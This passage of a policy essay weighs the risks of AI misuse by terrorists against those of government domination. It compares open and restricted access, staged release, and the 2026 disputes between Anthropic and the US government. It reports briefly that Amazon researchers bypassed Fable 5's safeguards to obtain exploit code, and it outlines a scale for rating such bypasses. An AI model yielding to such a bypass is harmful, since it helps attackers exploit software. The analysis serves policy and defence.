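The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider a sudden break much less likely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. After a method is invented, companies still have to build useful products and people have to change how they work, which took factories decades after electric motors arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

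"AI as Normal Technology" argues that defences against misuse mostly belong outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can check who sent it and where its links lead. If this is right, a model's failure to refuse is less alarming than it looks, because the attacker still has to get past the filter and the checks at the victim's bank. The argument is less reassuring in biology, where there may be very few checks to stop someone from following dangerous instructions in a private laboratory.

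Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated the position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on its capabilities. But they call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They want institutions to reform, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. A society is resilient if it can absorb harm and recover from it, for example because its hospitals can work on paper records for a week and its power companies keep spare transformers.

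These views overlap with the pessimists' more than the word "normal" suggests. Both sides think safeguards inside models are unreliable and today's institutions are badly prepared. They disagree mainly about how much time there is. But slow organisational change puts defenders at a disadvantage. Hospitals, power companies and volunteer software projects have to test each update, find the money for it and train people, often in thousands of places, while an attacker has to change only one small team. Boko Haram took up chatbots quickly, while much of the open-source world is still working through flaws it heard about in the spring.

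But attackers are also slow. Most terrorists prefer familiar weapons, and even a well-equipped group may take years to learn to use a new one well, which would give governments time to strengthen the services that an attack would hit. Resilience also helps even if nobody predicts the attack correctly. If a cyberattack would close a region's hospitals for ten days and better preparation cuts this to one, patients lose 90% less care, whoever the attackers were and however they got in. Resilience helps much less when the harm is immediate and irreversible, as it would be if nuclear weapons were easy to make.

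### Protection from one's own government

The police can protect people from terrorists because they have the power to watch, search and arrest. But they take orders from the government, so if the government is the threat, better policing makes the threat worse.

| Defence | Against terrorists | Against one's own government |
|---|---|---|
| AI analysis of messages and payments | May reveal a plot | Gives the government more power |
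| Repairing software | Removes ways to break in | Makes phones harder to spy on, but not records that companies must hand over |
| Vaccines and disease detection | Limit an epidemic | No help |
| Spare equipment and backup systems | Shorten a disruption | Little help |
| Courts, elections and a free press | Little direct help | The main protection |

Unlike most defences, fixing software flaws helps against both terrorists and despots. A dissident whose phone has no known flaws is harder to spy on, and the phone maker pays for that security, so the dissident doesn't have to match the government's spending. But these fixes don't protect call records that a government can order the mobile operator to hand over.

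The CSIS brief recommends independent audits, oversight by judges and clear accountability for AI used in counterterrorism. These protections are sensible where officials obey the courts, but a ruler who ignores court rulings can ignore auditors too, and will inherit whatever surveillance system a better government left behind. Limits on what data the state collects and keeps are harder to undo, because a new ruler can repeal a privacy law but can't search travel records that the previous government deleted or never kept.

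## Restricting access to AI or spreading it

Restricting the strongest AI to a few companies and officials would give terrorists fewer ways to get it, but would also give those few power over everyone else. Nobody would have a monopoly if anyone could download it, though some of the people who did might want to kill on a large scale.

The conflict between restricting AI and spreading it is sharpest over the second premise of the argument for worry, that people who want mass harm or domination will obtain advanced AI. Restricting a model keeps it from a terrorist but not from the president or chief executive who controls access. The choice also affects the third premise, because an open-weight model may give a terrorist a missing skill, while an exclusive one may let an official do without people who would refuse orders. Either choice can increase reach, the subject of the fourth premise.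 The owner of a single hosted model can reach every service that uses it, and an attacker with published weights can run as many copies as the available chips allow.

Access matters less to the other two premises. Restricting AI doesn't change whether some people want mass harm, although Forethought suggests that leaders might think of seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. Defences such as software repair and disease detection work without putting anyone in charge of a model.

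Restricting access to AI also affects foreign and domestic despots differently. American export controls can keep chips or a hosted model from a foreign ruler or a terrorist, but they don't restrain an American president, because the president's own officials grant the exceptions.

### How few is too few

There is a wide range between one holder and everybody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each organisation with the strongest AI has a 5% chance per decade of trying to seize power with it, and that every other holder independently has a 70% chance of stopping the attempt. Each holder also has a one-in-10,000 chance per decade of letting the AI reach someone who uses it for mass killing. With *n* holders, roughly,

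Chance of a takeover ≈ *n* × 0.05 × 0.3ⁿ⁻¹

Chance of a mass killing = 1 − 0.9999ⁿ

| Holders | Chance of a takeover | Chance of a mass killing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 3% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | Practically none | 10% |
| 10,000 | Practically none | 63% |

In this example, the first ten holders remove nearly all the risk of a takeover, while almost all the risk of mass killing comes from the thousands after them. Sharing the AI among a few holders could therefore be much safer than either a monopoly or publication. But the example assumes that the holders are independent. If all ten are companies in one country that obey its president, none of them will stop the president, and the chance of a presidential takeover returns to 5%.

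### The case for restriction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for restricting access in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They compare advanced AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which governments have mostly kept from terrorists by controlling the ingredients. They propose that governments track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, that companies guard their models' weights, and that models refuse dangerous requests except from customers with a legitimate need. Rival states could cooperate on this, they argue, because terrorists threaten all of them.

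Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy does not aim to give one country a monopoly on AI. They expect rival powers to sabotage any state that seems about to get one. The threat of sabotage may restrain governments in dealing with one another, but it does little to protect citizens from their own government.

### The case for open release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, judge an open-weight model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. An analyst first names a specific threat and describes the risk and defences that exist without open models. The analyst then shows what the open model adds, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. They found too little research to establish the marginal risk for several kinds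 of misuse. They also credit openness with letting more people decide how models behave, allowing outside researchers to examine them, and making society less dependent on a few companies.

Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release, but it can miss a gradual rise in risk. If each new open-weight model raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% over the previous one, no single release looks important, but 14 of them almost double the chance (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98). A regulator could avoid this by comparing new models with what was available on a fixed date, though the latest developer would then be blamed for risks that earlier ones created.

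Zhang adds that analysts often struggle to agree on what attackers could do without the model. Zhang also questions the argument that open models help defenders by letting more people look for flaws. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Defenders also can't yet fully trust AI tools in their most important systems.

Open weights also constrain despots less than they first appear to. An interior ministry can download the same model as a dissident, but it may have 16,000 chips to run it on, while the dissident may have one computer. Mali's surveillance platform already runs on local models. Open weights are more useful against a company or government that wants to be the only one with advanced AI, because universities, newspapers and rival companies can run their own copies.

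American law may also limit the choice. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Nobody yet knows whether courts will treat weights as speech, but Vagle (2026) recommends in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way. A US restriction also wouldn't bind the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models.

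### Staged access

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an example of staged access, in which a developer gives a new model to trusted organisations first. The US government adopted the idea in June 2026. Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and to choose those partners with officials. The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including such models where appropriate.

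Staged access threatens liberty less than permanent restriction does because the trusted partners' advantage is temporary. But somebody still has to choose those partners, and the head start may be too short, as Glasswing's was for much open-source software.

### The order that withdrew two models

The executive order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a few trusted organisations. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

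The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied, in effect, that the bypass added no risk. It tested eight other models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also argues that no developer can yet prevent every such bypass, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants this done through a transparent process set out in law.

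Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision to Congress in July, saying it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and needed no review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). The administration also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic says the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which makes it hard to weigh the government's evaluation against the company's tests.

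The legal basis is doubtful. Commerce had often used such letters to restrict chip exports to China, as Just Security notes, but a chip physically leaves the country. Under the export rules, releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States can also count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of a hosted model sees only its answers, not its weights, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

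Commerce could reply that distillation lets users copy some of a model's abilities from its answers. The essay counters that people can, with much effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rule on releases to foreigners exempts that version. A lawsuit filed on 23 June also disputes that access to a hosted model is a release.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

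### Whether testing has become licensing

On the day Lutnick approved the list, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It got permission for a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that a company can hardly treat the testing scheme as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. Kessler came close to confirming this when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal".

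The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It objects to the secrecy of the framework, which the administration reportedly completed in August but declined to publish. Officials could, for example, give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other, though nobody has shown that this has happened. The think tank wants any restriction to come with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule it.

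Some critics on the right share the worry. The James Madison Institute, which favours free markets, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions that start out reasonable and end with control over speech. But Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) objects in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the framework should have been mandatory. The two criticisms are compatible, because a mandatory test with published standards and a right of appeal could leave officials less room for favouritism than a voluntary one with secret rules.

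Testing also takes time. The political-risk company RANE (2026) warned in June that the new restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged behind the leading models by an average of four months since January, so a 30-day wait would use up about a quarter of an American developer's lead.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

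In another dispute, Anthropic sought to restrict the government, asking for assurances that the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to deploy autonomous weapons. Citing national security, the government rejected any restrictions, as Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

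In late February and early March 2026 the president and Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

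The Pentagon's supporters argue that an army can't depend on a supplier that may object in the middle of an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of an essential product. There is also a democratic argument for this, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive.

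Anthropic argues that the government could have bought from someone else. Its petition to the appeals court, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that a September ruling in the Pentagon's favour gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Few companies will refuse a contract term if they can lose their other customers for doing so.

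The government had used two different laws, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech and a denial of due process. The department remained free to choose another supplier by lawful means (MeriTalk). On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

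Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation that the panel upheld remains in force until the full court acts.

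Whoever wins, the dispute suggests that one company's contract terms are weak protection against government misuse. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic. A government would find a limit much harder to avoid if a law applied it to every supplier.

### Seven measures compared

| Measure | Effect on terrorists | Effect on despots | Main cost |
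|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Make hosted models riskier to use; no effect on downloaded ones | May help a ruler find critics | Privacy |
| Removing dangerous data from training | Withholds some skills, even with open weights | Almost none | A model less useful to scientists and defenders |
| Weight security | Small, since they can wait for open weights | Hinders foreign theft; restrains leaders at home only if it binds them too | Slower research |
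| Chip export controls | Very small | Limit the scale of AI abroad; no effect at home | Lost sales and enforcement |
| Government testing before release | Can reveal a danger in time to add safeguards | Gives the executive leverage over developers | Delay |
| Limits on government use | May slightly hinder the police | Strong while courts can enforce them | Slower police and military work |
| Several independent suppliers | More models to try | Hidden loyalties are easier to find, but a ruler can avoid a supplier that refuses | Duplicated spending |

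Identity checks would have made it harder for Boko Haram to use several accounts, though its foreign trainers might have supplied borrowed identities. But these checks also create a danger, because their records link a name to everything a person has asked. Fable 5 already required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that Anthropic could investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

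Removing dangerous data only partly avoids the dilemma. It keeps the missing skill from everyone who uses the resulting model, but the developer can keep a version that has it. Moonshot, for example, trained an uncut version of Kimi K3.1 Pro for comparison. The cuts also had only a modest effect on hacking, and surveillance relies mostly on reading, translating and sorting, which no developer would remove.

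Chip controls hinder a foreign government far more than a terrorist group, which may need only one server. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer has published weights, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Kessler's bureau asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. But S&P Global reports that as of mid-July, the bureau had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

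Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February that present tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Spending more on testing would not remove this limit. A government that required proof of safety could therefore block any model it chose.

### Measures that help against both dangers

Securing a model's weights can restrain both terrorists and would-be despots if the rules also apply to a company's own leaders. Forethought recommends protections strong enough to stop senior executives from using a model without its safeguards. A company could require three people from different departments to approve any copying of weights or any use of an unrestricted model. This rule would stop both a thief with one stolen password and a chief executive acting alone. However, researchers would have to wait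 for approvals, and in an emergency the company might need hours to do what one engineer could do in minutes.

Testing is safer for liberty if the president's officials aren't the only testers. Forethought wants legislatures to have their own technical experts, and an allied country's institute, such as Britain's AISI, could repeat the most important tests. The law could also let a developer release its model after 30 days unless the government persuades a court to block the release. But adding testers would require more specialists, who are scarce, and a model could leak from any organisation with early access.

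An agreed scale of severity would also limit arbitrary decisions. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a bypass on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily others can discover it

On such a scale, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first point if Anthropic's tests were right, and the government would have had to explain why it disagreed. But companies benefit from a lenient scale, so someone independent should decide which scores justify withdrawing a model.

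Identity checks do less harm if they cover only the riskiest abilities. Suppose a provider has 300 million users and 1% of them need advanced help with hacking or virology. Checking only those people creates 3 million identity records instead of 300 million. Some legitimate researchers would still lose access because they work alone or can't show the right documents. A terrorist who passed the check would have access to all the restricted abilities.

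Forethought recommends sharing the strongest models among several independent organisations so that no small group has sole access. These could include universities, courts, legislatures and rival companies, preferably in more than one country. Such sharing also fits the earlier arithmetic. If each organisation had the one-in-10,000 chance of a leak assumed above, adding 50 would raise the chance of a mass killing by about half a percentage point. They would also need enough chips to make serious use of the models, which could cost far more than the security.

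Forethought acknowledges that a determined leader could repeal many of these rules, but thinks restrictions built into the technology and oversight by people outside the leader's control are harder for one person to remove. It also argues for agreeing on these safeguards early, while powerful people don't yet know who among them would benefit from a coup and all have reason to fear someone else's.
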